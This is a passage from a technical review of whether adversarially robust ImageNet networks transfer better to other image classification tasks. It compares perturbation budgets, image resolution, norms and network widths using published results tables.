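The heavy losses in the ResNet-50 rows come from a large budget applied to photographs with many similar classes. They agree with Salman and colleagues' own results, in which the ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 beat the standard one on only three of the 12 datasets when the features were fixed. The Dogs dataset takes its pictures from ImageNet, which gives the more accurate ImageNet model an advantage, so that result needs some caution. Terzi and colleagues recommend adversarial training for a general-purpose feature extractor when the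 target task is unknown. Their results support that advice for digits, clothing and CIFAR images, but not for users likely to need fine distinctions between photographed objects.

They also trained their own source networks on CIFAR-100, using a budget of 1. The robust network did much better than the standard one on MNIST (94.96% against 79.46%) and SVHN (70.61% against 55.60%), but worse on CIFAR-10 (74.47% against 80.18%). The benefit for digits therefore does not depend on ImageNet or on one set of downloaded weights.

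*Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to much smaller networks, made by removing the smallest weights from standard and robust ImageNet models before adapting them to new tasks. With fixed features, the robust ResNet-50 led by more than 11.75 points on CIFAR-100, even with up to 92% of its weights removed. When Fu and colleagues removed 70% of the weights and retrained all the remaining ones, the lead was 1.95 points. They chose ε separately for each task, as Salman and colleagues had done, which gave the robust models the same selection advantage. When they pruned in repeated rounds and removed more than 95% of the weights, the standard model did better on CIFAR-100.

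### Robustness and accuracy as opposing influences

To reconcile such mixed results with the evidence that ImageNet accuracy helps transfer, Salman and colleagues propose that robustness and accuracy both help, but that adversarial training increases robustness while reducing accuracy. If two networks are equal in one of these properties, the network with more of the other should transfer better. Whether adversarial training helps on a given dataset then depends on whether the Gain in robustness outweighs the loss of accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues compared only standard networks, which all have very little robustness, so differences in accuracy could have largely determined their results.

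To test the role of accuracy, Salman and colleagues trained six more architectures, each with ε = 0 and ε = 3, and retrained the whole network on the target data. The robust versions scored between 41.03% and 66.12% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variance in transfer accuracy among the robust networks and 79% among the standard ones. Across all seven datasets, it explained more of the variance for robust networks on three and less on four. With only six networks, a single failure can distort these results. The robust MNASNet, a small architecture for phones, reached only 26.98% on Flowers, while the other five scored above 91%. Still, the more accurate robust networks generally transferred better.

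The part about robustness is harder to test, because a robust network usually has to be larger to match a standard one on ImageNet. The robust DenseNet-161 and the standard MobileNet-v2 have similar ImageNet accuracy, at 66.12% and 65.26%. DenseNet-161 transferred better on six of the seven datasets, including CIFAR-100, where it reached 88.65% against 80.02%. But it has about eight times as many weights, which could account for the difference. Compared with a standard DenseNet-161, which is 11 points more accurate on ImageNet, the robust version transferred better only on the two CIFAR datasets.

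The ResNet-50 models with the smallest budgets (0.01, 0.03 and 0.05) allow a cleaner comparison, because they have the same architecture as the standard model and almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Testing them on 12 datasets gives 36 comparisons with the standard model. With fixed features, the robust model did better in 25 of them, including all six on CIFAR. On CIFAR-100, a budget of 0.05 raised accuracy from 57.94% to 63.13%. After full retraining, the robust models did better in 19 comparisons, worse in 16 and equally well in one, which is close to what chance would produce. The comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same standard model. They support a separate benefit from robustness when features are fixed, mainly on CIFAR, but give little sign of a general benefit when all the weights are retrained.

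### Other uses of robust features, and other ways to get them

If robust features are more general, they should also help when the new task has no training examples. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained networks on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and tested them directly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. A standard network got 53.98% right. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 raised accuracy to 77.26%, and even a budget of 1/255 raised it to 75.99%. When networks were trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, the best robust model got 82.41% right, compared with 75.14% for the standard network. With a large budget, accuracy on USPS fell to 73.99%, slightly below the standard network's.

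They also tested whether a network trained only to name bird species could locate the bird. They drew a box around the image regions that contributed most to the network's answer, and counted it as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The standard ResNet-50 located 60.37% of the birds and the best robust one located 77.93%, although the robust one was slightly less accurate at naming the species (78.69% against 81.12%).

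These experiments do not involve ImageNet pretraining followed by adaptation, so they are only indirect evidence about which pretrained model to choose. They do suggest that adversarial training may not be essential. Aggarwal and colleagues got about 90% of the improvement on both digit tasks by adding random Gaussian noise to the training images instead of adversarial perturbations. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet with randomised smoothing, a defence that relies on random noise, produced pruned networks that transferred better than standard ones, though not as well as adversarially trained ones.

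Not every restriction of this kind works as well. Salman and colleagues also tried networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which keeps the shapes in each photograph but replaces its textures with those of a painting. Adversarially robust models transferred better than these networks on every dataset in the comparison, even though one might expect training on Stylized ImageNet to produce general features too, since people easily recognise objects in its pictures. A referee asked how the networks had been trained, because there are several ways to train on Stylized ImageNet, with or without the original photographs.

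Data augmentation can also make a network more robust. *HybridAugment++* (2023) trains a ResNet-50 on images with altered frequency content, and this network outperforms a standardly trained one on most of the target datasets. It is also more accurate on ImageNet, so either its robustness or its accuracy could explain the better transfer.

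## How the perturbation budget and the detail in target images change the result

Salman and colleagues trained nine robust versions of ResNet-50, each with a different ℓ2 budget. For some target datasets, the choice of budget affects accuracy more than the choice between a robust and a standard model. On Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, with fixed features, the best robust version scored 0.35 points above the standard network, while the version with a budget of 3 scored 8.38 points below the standard network.

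### Large budgets help on CIFAR and hurt on most photographs

With fixed features, the ε = 3 network scored 94.77% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.61% for the standard network. It also did better on CIFAR-100 and Aircraft, but worse on the other nine datasets. On Birdsnap, which covers 500 bird species, it scored 37.10%, compared with 48.35% for the standard network. On Pets it scored 82.54%, compared with 90.92%, and it trailed by a similar margin on DTD, a texture dataset.

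Even small budgets help on CIFAR-10. In a second run, accuracy rose from 79.63% with standard training to 83.88% at ε = 0.05, 89.35% at 0.25 and 92.89% at 1. It peaked at 94.81% with ε = 3 and fell to 94.23% at 5. A budget of 0.25 gave almost two thirds of the maximum gain while lowering ImageNet accuracy by less than two points.

On most of the other datasets, accuracy improves little at any budget. Choosing the best ε for each one raised this network's accuracy by 0.35 points on Pets and 0.13 on SUN397, or about 13 and 26 test images.

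Results on Aircraft are mixed. Its 100 classes are aircraft variants that can be hard to tell apart, yet the ResNet-50 did better at ε = 3 than with standard training. The smaller ResNet-18 scored 38.69% with standard training, peaked at 41.40% at ε = 0.5, and fell to 36.47% at ε = 3.

Salman and colleagues report that the best perturbation budget ε is 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and that budgets about ten times smaller tend to work better on other datasets. For ResNet-50, however, the best budget on CIFAR-100 was also 3. Their widest network is an exception and gains on CIFAR even from the smallest budgets.

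### Full retraining softens the losses

Retraining all the weights allows a network to relearn detail that adversarial training removed. The table shows Salman and colleagues' results from retraining the same ResNet-50 models this way. The last two columns show the best robust version and its lead over the standard network.

| Target dataset | Standard | Robust, ε = 3 | Difference, in points | Best robust version | Difference, in points |
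|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.02% | 87.26% | +2.24 | 87.26% (ε = 3) | +2.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.20% | 98.15% | +0.95 | 98.15% (ε = 3) | +0.95 |
| Food | 87.57% | 86.97% | −0.60 | 87.46% (ε = 0.05) | −0.11 |
| Cars | 90.97% | 89.85% | −1.12 | 90.83% (ε = 0.03) | −0.14 |
| Caltech-101 | 93.42% | 91.79% | −1.63 | 94.53% (ε = 0.03) | +1.11 |
| Birdsnap | 73.38% | 71.71% | −1.67 | 73.52% (ε = 0.01) | +0.14 |
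| Aircraft | 85.62% | 83.66% | −1.96 | 85.72% (ε = 0.05) | +0.10 |
| Flowers | 96.65% | 94.62% | −2.03 | 96.81% (ε = 0.01) | +0.16 |
| SUN397 | 62.24% | 59.27% | −2.97 | 62.12% (ε = 0.01) | −0.12 |
| Caltech-256 | 84.19% | 80.15% | −4.04 | 84.54% (ε = 0.05) | +0.35 |
| Pets | 93.49% | 89.41% | −4.08 | 93.61% (ε = 0.01) | +0.12 |
| DTD | 75.09% | 70.00% | −5.09 | 74.77% (ε = 0.01) | −0.32 |

At ε = 3, the robust network now leads only on the two CIFAR datasets, and its lead on Aircraft has become a two-point loss. But the large losses have shrunk, from 11.25 points to 1.67 on Birdsnap and by roughly half on Pets and DTD. Birdsnap has almost 33,000 training images, while Pets and DTD have fewer than 4,000 each, so having more data to relearn from may partly explain why the gap narrows more on Birdsnap.

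Choosing ε separately for each dataset removes most of the losses, but the remaining gains are mostly small. The gain exceeds half a point on only three datasets, and on four the standard network beats every robust version. Gains of 0.1 or 0.2 points are too small to trust, because when Salman and colleagues ran the standard and the ε = 3 network on CIFAR-100 a second time, the scores changed by 0.13 and 0.19 points.

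### The granularity hypothesis

Salman and colleagues suggest that a budget that helps so much on CIFAR can do harm on Pets because the datasets differ in granularity, meaning how fine the features are that separate the classes. They illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which every image is black except for one pixel, whose value is 0 in the first class and δ in the second, so the two kinds of image are a distance δ apart. A linear rule can separate them however small δ is, so they expect a standard network to transfer perfectly. A robust network, by contrast, has learned to give the same answer for images that lie within ε of each other. If δ is smaller than ε, the network has been trained to ignore changes as small as the difference between the classes, and the new last layer receives features that hardly differ.

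Real photographs are much further apart than these images. If two of them differ by a tenth of the brightness range in every pixel value, their ℓ2 distance is about 39, or 13 times a budget of 3. But most of that distance comes from pose, lighting and background, which don't determine the class. The hypothesis depends on the size of the change that would turn an image of one class into an image of another.

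Suppose two species of bird differ only in a pale patch near the eye. The patch covers 20×20 pixels and is brighter by 0.05 in each of the three colour channels, or about 13 grey levels. This difference has an ℓ2 length of 0.05 × √1,200, or about 1.7. A network trained with ε = 0.5 can still rely on the patch, because an attacker with that budget can remove less than a third of it. Training with ε = 3 discourages the network from relying on it, because an attacker could add or remove the whole patch within the budget.

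The one-pixel example probably overstates the effect. Adversarial training only requires the network to keep predicting the right ImageNet label, so the features may still change slightly when the patch appears. A new last layer can amplify a small change if it is consistent, but it may not learn to do so from a few dozen training images per class that also vary in many other ways.

*Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) gives some independent support for the premise that similar classes are separated by small distances. It proposes a numerical measure of granularity, which Salman and colleagues say they lack. One of its experiments fine-tunes a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 separately on three sets of 50 classes from a bird species dataset, then attacks the resulting networks with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. The attack succeeded more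 easily when the distinctions between classes were finer. The experiment did not involve robust pretraining, so it does not show whether finer classes also need a smaller ε.

The results on full-size photographs fit the hypothesis less well if granularity means how similar the classes look to a person. After full retraining, a perturbation budget of 3 lowered accuracy by 4.04 points on Caltech-256, whose classes are everyday objects, but by only 1.12 on Cars and 1.67 on Birdsnap. The amount of training data can't explain this, since Cars has about half as many images as Caltech-256. The robust network also did better on Aircraft with fixed features, which doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. Terzi and colleagues instead attribute losses of this kind to standard features having an advantage on datasets that resemble ImageNet, which fits the Caltech-256 result better.

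### Shrinking every dataset to 32×32 pixels

Salman and colleagues had no measure of granularity, so they used image resolution as a crude substitute. The test procedure enlarges CIFAR images to 256×256 pixels before cropping, which turns each original pixel into a block of about 64. A difference of d in one original pixel value then has an ℓ2 length of 8d after enlargement. Enlarged CIFAR images should therefore tolerate a larger perturbation budget than photographs that were already large.

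To give the twelve datasets the same resolution, Salman and colleagues shrank all the images to 32×32 pixels, enlarged them again and repeated the transfer experiments. Images in the two CIFAR datasets are already this size, so for them the experiment is just a second run. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Target dataset, shrunk and enlarged | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: ε = 3 | Difference, in points | Full network: standard | Full network: ε = 3 | Difference, in points |
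|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 56.55% | 78.86% | +22.31 | 82.18% | 85.88% | +3.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.01% | 79.50% | +21.49 | 85.15% | 87.45% | +2.30 |
| Caltech-256 | 42.73% | 59.79% | +17.06 | 68.02% | 69.90% | +1.88 |
| Pets | 53.98% | 69.43% | +15.45 | 82.34% | 81.87% | −0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.63% | 94.81% | +15.18 | 97.30% | 98.27% | +0.97 |
| Aircraft | 15.87% | 28.59% | +12.72 | 65.77% | 68.02% | +2.25 |
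| Flowers | 66.65% | 78.31% | +11.66 | 88.75% | 88.67% | −0.08 |
| Cars | 13.16% | 24.19% | +11.03 | 74.84% | 75.19% | +0.35 |
| SUN397 | 23.62% | 33.90% | +10.28 | 44.64% | 47.47% | +2.83 |
| Food | 36.46% | 46.45% | +9.99 | 75.83% | 75.76% | −0.07 |
| Birdsnap | 13.85% | 22.98% | +9.13 | 52.28% | 51.72% | −0.56 |
| DTD | 41.28% | 43.83% | +2.55 | 50.69% | 54.26% | +3.57 |

With fixed features, the ε = 3 ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 now both beat their standard counterparts on all twelve datasets. The best budget for ResNet-50 is 3 on nine datasets, 5 on DTD, and 1 on Birdsnap and Pets, with 70.16% accuracy on Pets. Accuracy rises with ε in much the same way on every dataset, as it does on CIFAR.

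The classes are the same as before and only the detail in the images changed, so the best ε must depend on that detail as well as on how similar the classes are.

The shift also occurs with full retraining, but it is smaller. At ε = 3, the comparison shifted in favour of the robust network on all ten datasets whose images Salman and colleagues actually shrank. The largest change was on DTD, where the robust network went from 5.09 points behind to 3.57 points ahead.

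Shrinking the images lowers both networks' accuracy, so there is no reason to do it when sharp photographs are available. On Pets with fixed features, accuracy drops 37 points for the standard network and 13 points for the robust network (ε = 3), which is why the robust network does better on the shrunken images.

### Lost detail or tolerance of blur?

Another explanation for the downscaling result is that robust networks cope better with blurred images. An image shrunk to 32×32 pixels and then enlarged eightfold looks very blurred. The standard network learned from sharp photographs, so its features may be unreliable on anything else, whatever the target classes are.

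The argument about distances applies less directly to these images than to CIFAR. Suppose that shrinking averages each 8×8 block of a large photograph and that enlarging repeats the average. A difference of d in a single pixel value then becomes 64 differences of d/64, with an ℓ2 length of d/8, while a difference that is uniform within each block keeps its length. The procedure can therefore never increase the distance between two photographs. It removes the fine differences between the classes of Pets and leaves the coarse ones unchanged. It therefore tests what happens when no network can use fine detail, where tolerance of blur would also be an advantage.

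In an experiment with six CIFAR-10 networks, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial training made a network more resistant to corruptions in high frequencies (patterns that change from one pixel to the next) but less resistant to corruptions in low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) classifies blur as a high-frequency corruption because it weakens edges. It also notes that training a network to rely less on high frequencies considerably lowers its accuracy on clean images.

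Utrera and colleagues removed detail from Caltech-101 images by either lowering the resolution to 32×32 pixels or filtering out roughly the highest 14% of frequencies. They then retrained the last layer and three blocks of a robust network and a standard one. The robust network scored 83.7% on the low-resolution images and 85.3% on the filtered ones, 4.6 points above the standard network both times (79.1% and 80.7%). Enlarging small images makes them blocky, but filtering does not, so the robust network's lead does not depend on blockiness. The test cannot show whether robust features are better suited to coarse differences or just less disturbed by missing edges.

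The standard network's unfamiliarity with blurred images can explain a large part of the robust network's lead in the fixed-feature tests, but probably not all of it. If unfamiliarity were the only cause, fully retraining both networks on thousands of blurred images should remove the lead. It does on Pets, Flowers, Food and Birdsnap, where leads of 9 to 15 points disappear. On Caltech-101, DTD and SUN397, the robust network still leads by about three to four points.

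The standard network's scores may be too low for another reason, since Kornblith and colleagues got far higher fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture. Whatever lowered its accuracy on small, enlarged CIFAR images would presumably also lower it on small, enlarged pictures of cats and cars. The robust networks' true fixed-feature leads on the shrunken datasets may therefore be much smaller than the table shows.

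Both explanations assume that a network that responds weakly to fine detail loses accuracy when the detail identifies the class and is less affected when the detail is missing. They make different predictions for sharp photographs of very different things. Under the granularity hypothesis, a large budget should do little harm because the classes are far apart. If tolerance of blur matters instead, a large budget should bring no benefit. A budget of 3 did worse on both Caltech datasets at full resolution, which favours the blur explanation, although the datasets' similarity to ImageNet could also be responsible.

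A cleaner test would be to pretrain a standard network on blurred ImageNet photographs and adapt it to the shrunken datasets. If it matched the robust networks, blur would be a sufficient explanation. Salman and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they say their experiment is not conclusive.

### ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets

Salman and colleagues also pretrained ResNet-50 models with five ℓ∞ budgets and adapted them to the two CIFAR datasets:

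| ℓ∞ budget | ImageNet | CIFAR-10: fixed features | CIFAR-10: full network | CIFAR-100: fixed features | CIFAR-100: full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.80% | 78.16% | 97.14% | 55.57% | 84.75% |
| 0.5/255 | 73.73% | 90.55% | 97.69% | 72.89% | 86.12% |
| 1/255 | 72.05% | 91.51% | 97.84% | 74.16% | 86.48% |
| 2/255 | 69.10% | 92.74% | 97.98% | 76.22% | 87.06% |
| 4/255 | 63.86% | 93.35% | 97.92% | 77.17% | 86.90% |
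| 8/255 | 54.53% | 93.68% | 98.01% | 76.70% | 86.21% |

The pattern is similar to the one for ℓ2 budgets. The smallest budget brings most of the gain, and CIFAR-100 peaks at a smaller budget than CIFAR-10, as expected if a hundred classes require finer distinctions than ten.

The networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 differ by only about one point in ImageNet accuracy, so they can be used to compare the two norms. With fixed features on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 network leads by 1.4 points (94.77% against 93.35%). But the standard network in the ℓ2 experiments also scored 1.45 points higher than the one in the ℓ∞ experiments, so the lead may come from differences between the runs rather than from the norm. After full retraining, the ℓ2 network leads by 0.23 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.36 on CIFAR-100. These results give no strong reason to choose one norm over the other.

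Utrera and colleagues do find an advantage for ℓ2. They compared a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 to networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, retraining three blocks of each on six datasets with ten amounts of training data. The ℓ2 network did best among the robust models in 49 of the 60 comparisons. With 3,200 target images, it did best on every dataset, as the table shows. KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters.

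| Target dataset | Standard | ℓ2, 3 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 51.46% | 56.91% | 55.79% | 51.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.77% | 87.56% | 87.34% | 85.07% |
| SVHN | 74.31% | 85.55% | 81.57% | 84.40% |
| KMNIST | 81.42% | 89.68% | 88.26% | 89.14% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.97% | 89.43% | 89.11% | 88.89% |
| MNIST | 96.40% | 98.13% | 97.93% | 98.10% |

Most of these margins are small. On the full CIFAR-100 training set the 4/255 network was slightly ahead, and on KMNIST the 8/255 network was ahead at several training set sizes, including 800 images (80.68% against 79.67%). The comparison also uses only one pretrained network per budget. The ℓ2 network's ImageNet accuracy lies between those of the two ℓ∞ networks (62.42% and 47.91%), so it may have done well because its restriction was suitably strong. An ℓ∞ budget of 5/255 or 6/255, which Utrera and colleagues did not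 test, might have done as well.

In the two ℓ∞ columns, the larger budget was better on SVHN and KMNIST, and the smaller one was better on both CIFAR datasets. Images in all four datasets are small and become blurred when enlarged, so tolerance of blur cannot easily explain why the better budget differs. The granularity of the classes can explain it, since digits and characters differ in thick strokes while some CIFAR classes differ in subtler ways. Utrera and colleagues instead attribute the difference to similarity to ImageNet, arguing that a large budget destroys low-level ImageNet features that are still useful on CIFAR but matter less for digits.

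Searching for adversarial perturbations during training seems to matter more than how the search is done. Utrera and colleagues found that, at the same ℓ2 budget of 3, source models trained with twenty attack steps transferred only slightly better than a model trained with one. Training with random Gaussian noise helped less than either, but the resulting model still transferred better than one trained normally.

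### Choosing a budget for a new task

Someone who plans to retrain the whole network and knows nothing else about the task has little reason to pick a robust ResNet-50. Averaged over Salman and colleagues' twelve datasets, the standard network reaches 85.40% accuracy after full retraining. The best single perturbation budget, ε = 0.03, gives 85.47%, a gain too small to matter. Accuracy then falls to 85.11% at ε = 0.5, 84.64% at 1 and 83.57% at 3.

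The resolution of the target images is the most useful guide to choosing a budget. If they are about as small as CIFAR's, an ℓ2 budget (ε) of 1 to 3 is a sensible first choice, especially with frozen features. After full retraining on CIFAR, accuracy differs by less than 0.2 points between ε = 1 and ε = 3, and ε = 1 is safer if some classes are hard to tell apart. For sharp photographs, the standard network and one or two robust ones with budgets below 0.5 are better candidates, because a budget of 3 can lower accuracy by more than ten points when the features are frozen.

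Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, retrained four of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 models for two other tasks, object detection and labelling every pixel of a scene. Here too, models trained with larger budgets performed worse on unaltered images.

Trying several budgets on held-out data works when the differences in accuracy are large, but there may be too few images to detect small ones. Setting aside a fifth of the Pets training set gives 736 images for choosing a budget, and at 90% accuracy the standard error of a score is about 1.1 points. Comparing the models on the same images reduces the noise somewhat, but the 0.35 points that the best budget gains on this dataset would still be hard to detect.

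No published method appears to predict the best pretraining budget from a target dataset. The score in *Measuring Dataset Granularity* is an obvious candidate, since one could compute it for all twelve datasets and compare it with the best ε on each. Utrera and colleagues suggest a related study as future work. They expect robust models to transfer slightly worse when the target labels are closely related, and note that closeness is hard to measure.

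*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) examines the choice of ε during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It starts from standard backbones and applies adversarial training only on the target task. Even with small perturbations, accuracy on unattacked images often fell well below that of ordinary fine-tuning, and the size of the drop depended on both the backbone and the task. The paper proposes varying ε on a schedule during fine-tuning, which improved both accuracy and robustness. This does not help with choosing between pretrained networks that each have a fixed ε.

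## How width and architecture change the result

An ordinary ResNet-50 gains little from robust pretraining when the target images are sharp photographs. Salman and colleagues report that robust models transferred better as width increased, while standard models levelled off or got worse. If this holds generally, wider networks gain more from robust pretraining.

The comparison used ResNet-50 at three widths, labelled x1, x2 and x4. Each block has three convolutional layers. The first reduces the number of channels, the second works on the reduced set, and the third expands it again. Widening the network increases only the number of channels in the reduced set. In the last block, the channel counts are 2,048-512-2,048 at x1 and 2,048-1,024-2,048 at x2, according to PyTorch's documentation page for the x2 network, *torchvision.models.wide resnet50 2*. At x4, the middle count rises to 2,048,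 and the convolutions in that block have about 46 million weights, compared with 4.5 million at x1.

All three versions still produce 2,048 features, so a new last layer has the same number of weights to fit at each width. If a wider network does better with frozen features, the improvement must come from better features rather than more of them.

### Transfer accuracy at three widths

The table shows Salman and colleagues' fixed-feature accuracy for standard networks and for robust ones with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

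| Target dataset | Standard, x1 | Standard, x2 | Standard, x4 | ε = 3, x1 | ε = 3, x2 | ε = 3, x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 81.31% | 79.81% | 94.77% | 95.12% | 95.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 60.14% | 57.68% | 79.43% | 80.61% | 81.08% |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 37.59% | 35.74% | 39.32% | 40.16% | 40.88% |
| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 47.54% | 45.45% | 37.10% | 38.23% | 39.91% |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 90.12% | 89.34% | 87.43% | 88.62% | 89.10% |
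| Caltech-256 | 82.21% | 82.78% | 82.68% | 75.42% | 77.48% | 79.24% |
| Cars | 44.52% | 44.63% | 43.01% | 40.34% | 41.35% | 43.26% |
| DTD | 68.14% | 70.09% | 67.85% | 59.59% | 59.95% | 60.67% |
| Flowers | 91.28% | 91.90% | 90.67% | 86.49% | 86.73% | 86.96% |
| Food | 65.49% | 65.80% | 65.04% | 58.90% | 59.19% | 60.48% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 91.81% | 91.83% | 82.54% | 84.51% | 86.75% |
| SUN397 | 54.69% | 55.57% | 55.92% | 49.30% | 50.16% | 52.21% |

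The robust network improves on every dataset as width increases from x1 to x2 and again from x2 to x4, with an average total gain of 2.1 points. The standard network improves from x1 to x2 on eleven of the twelve datasets, then gets worse from x2 to x4 on ten of them.

From x1 to x2, however, standard and robust networks gain about the same amount, 0.8 and 1.0 points on average. They diverge only at x4. Salman and colleagues pretrained one network for each combination of width and budget, so the finding that standard networks stop benefiting from width depends on a single standard x4 network.

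A NeurIPS referee thought the paper by Salman and colleagues had too little evidence for general conclusions about width, because it compared only four networks and wider networks are also more complex. The referee suggested comparing more networks that differ in width but not in complexity.

After full retraining, standard networks improve from width x1 to x2 on all twelve datasets and from x2 to x4 on nine. Robust networks gain more on several datasets, so those trained with a large perturbation budget (ε) almost catch up. On Caltech-256, the ε = 3 network was 4.04 points behind the standard one at x1 and 0.47 behind at x4. Its deficit shrank from 2.97 to 0.86 points on SUN397 and from 1.67 to 0.46 on Birdsnap.

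One likely reason is that wide networks lose less accuracy in adversarial training. The ImageNet accuracy of the ε = 3 networks rises from 62.83% at x1 to 66.90% at x2 and 69.67% at x4, a gain of 6.8 points. The standard networks gain only 2.1 points, from 75.80% to 77.91%. If higher ImageNet accuracy improves transfer at a fixed level of robustness, as Salman and colleagues propose, robust networks should benefit more from width than standard ones.

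### Do standard networks stop benefiting from width?

Salman and colleagues say the decline of their standard x4 network agrees with earlier work, which they summarise as showing that extra width hurts transfer. Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues (2014) reached a milder conclusion in *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation*. They compared frozen features from four convolutional networks with 14 to 138 million weights. The largest network did best at recognising objects, indoor scenes, object attributes, and breeds of cats and dogs, but it did worse at retrieval, which means finding other photographs of the same scene, building or sculpture.

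Azizpour and colleagues conclude that width helps on tasks close to ImageNet classification and seems to harm transfer to distant ones. Salman and colleagues' twelve datasets are all classification tasks, and one is a set of cat and dog breeds that Azizpour and colleagues also used, so the earlier result gives little reason to expect wider networks to transfer worse to them. The earlier comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the largest network had six convolutional layers instead of five, and different filter sizes.

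More recent evidence suggests that standard networks can keep improving as they get wider. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) compares SimCLR, its method for pretraining without labels, with standard ResNet-50 networks trained on labelled ImageNet images. Widening the standard networks from x1 to x4 improved their results with fixed features on ten of twelve target datasets. The average gain across all twelve was 1.9 points, close to the 2.1 points that Salman and colleagues' robust networks gained. After full retraining, the standard x4 network beat the x1 network on eleven datasets.

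Two differences limit the comparison. SimCLR's x4 network is wider in every layer, which gives the last layer more features to work with. It was also trained for 1,000 passes through ImageNet instead of 90, with stronger random changes to colour and sharpness. But these results do show that standard features don't always stop improving at four times the usual width.

With fixed features, a wide standard network matched or beat the best robust network of Salman and colleagues on all eleven datasets that the two studies share. The lead was negligible on CIFAR-10 (95.7% against 95.50%) and CIFAR-100 (81.2% against 81.16%), but almost 20 points on Aircraft (63.8% against 44.24%). Better fitting of the last layer probably accounts for part of the lead, and some of the data splits differ. After full retraining, the standard network did better on five datasets and the robust one on five, with a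 tie on Cars.

The networks pretrained with SimCLR gained even more from width, an average of 6.8 points with fixed features, and their ImageNet accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.5%. SimCLR trains a network to give similar features to two randomly altered copies of the same image, without adversarial perturbations. A large benefit from width is therefore not specific to robust networks. It may be typical of training objectives that narrow networks perform poorly on.

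### The jump at the smallest budget

In Salman and colleagues' results, the x4 network trained with the tiny budget of ε = 0.01 has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the standard x4 network (78.02% and 77.91%), but its features transfer far better. The same budget has little effect at the other widths. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the standard network to the one trained with ε = 0.01.

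| Target dataset | x1, fixed features | x2, fixed features | x4, fixed features | x4, full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +2.12 | −0.62 | +15.20 | +2.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | +2.51 | −0.33 | +10.09 | +0.88 |
| Aircraft | +1.38 | −2.37 | +8.02 | +0.79 |
| Birdsnap | +0.51 | −0.07 | +5.27 | +0.84 |
| Food | −0.10 | −1.74 | +4.22 | +0.45 |
| Caltech-101 | +1.27 | −0.15 | +2.86 | +0.84 |
| Cars | +0.46 | −1.96 | +2.85 | −0.30 |
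| SUN397 | +0.13 | −1.22 | +2.83 | +1.17 |
| Caltech-256 | +0.10 | +0.16 | +2.39 | +0.97 |
| DTD | +2.07 | −2.20 | +2.10 | +0.85 |
| Flowers | −0.85 | −1.04 | +1.17 | −0.49 |
| Pets | +0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | +0.33 |

With fixed features, the average change is +0.8 points at x1, −1.0 at x2 and +4.7 at x4. The x4 network gains on every dataset except Pets, where it stays level. With full retraining, its average gain falls to 0.75 points, which is still larger than the gains of 0.02 at x1 and 0.12 at x2.

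Robustness is unlikely to have caused the jump. It would have to help a wide network greatly at a budget that hardly affects a network half as wide, even though more robustness lowers the wide network's accuracy at larger budgets. On Food, the x4 network's accuracy falls steadily from 69.26% at ε = 0.01 to 68.15% at 0.1, 66.32% at 0.5 and 60.48% at 3. Extending that trend back to ε = 0 suggests about 69% for a standard network, but the standard x4 network scored 65.04%. On SUN397, accuracy also falls, from 58.75% at ε = 0.01 to 55.99% at 0.5, while the standard network scored only 55.92%.

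A second explanation is that the standard x4 network is unusually weak, which would account for both the jump and the decline from x2 to x4. This network trails the x4 network with ε = 0.01 on eleven datasets, so any fault must lie in the pretrained network or in how it was used each time, not in one bad adaptation run. Such runs do occur. On Cars, for example, the x4 network with ε = 0.5 scored 38.77%, about ten points less than the networks with the next smaller and next larger budgets.

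Third, the robust x4 networks may have had a better training recipe than the standard one. Small changes in recipe had effects this large in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* similarly reports that longer training with stronger augmentation did not raise the ImageNet accuracy of its standard networks, but clearly improved their fixed features on some target datasets.

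Salman and colleagues say they used the same training procedure for all their ImageNet models. They also say they lacked the resources to train the x4 network at as many budgets as the others, yet their tables list it at all nine. They may have trained some of the x4 networks after writing that sentence, which would make an accidental difference in training procedure more likely, but this is only a guess. Neither Salman and colleagues nor the NeurIPS referees discuss the jump.

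Other researchers could check whether the standard x4 network is a weak baseline. Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), a public collection of the pretrained networks, includes the x4 network with ε = 0.01. The training code might reveal a difference in the recipe, but BenjoCowley reported in *Link to code is broken* that the collection's link to it does not work. The most direct test would be to train one or two more standard x4 networks with the same code as the robust ones. If they also scored about 80% on CIFAR-10 with fixed features, that would rule out a weak baseline.

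### How much of the robust advantage depends on the x4 networks

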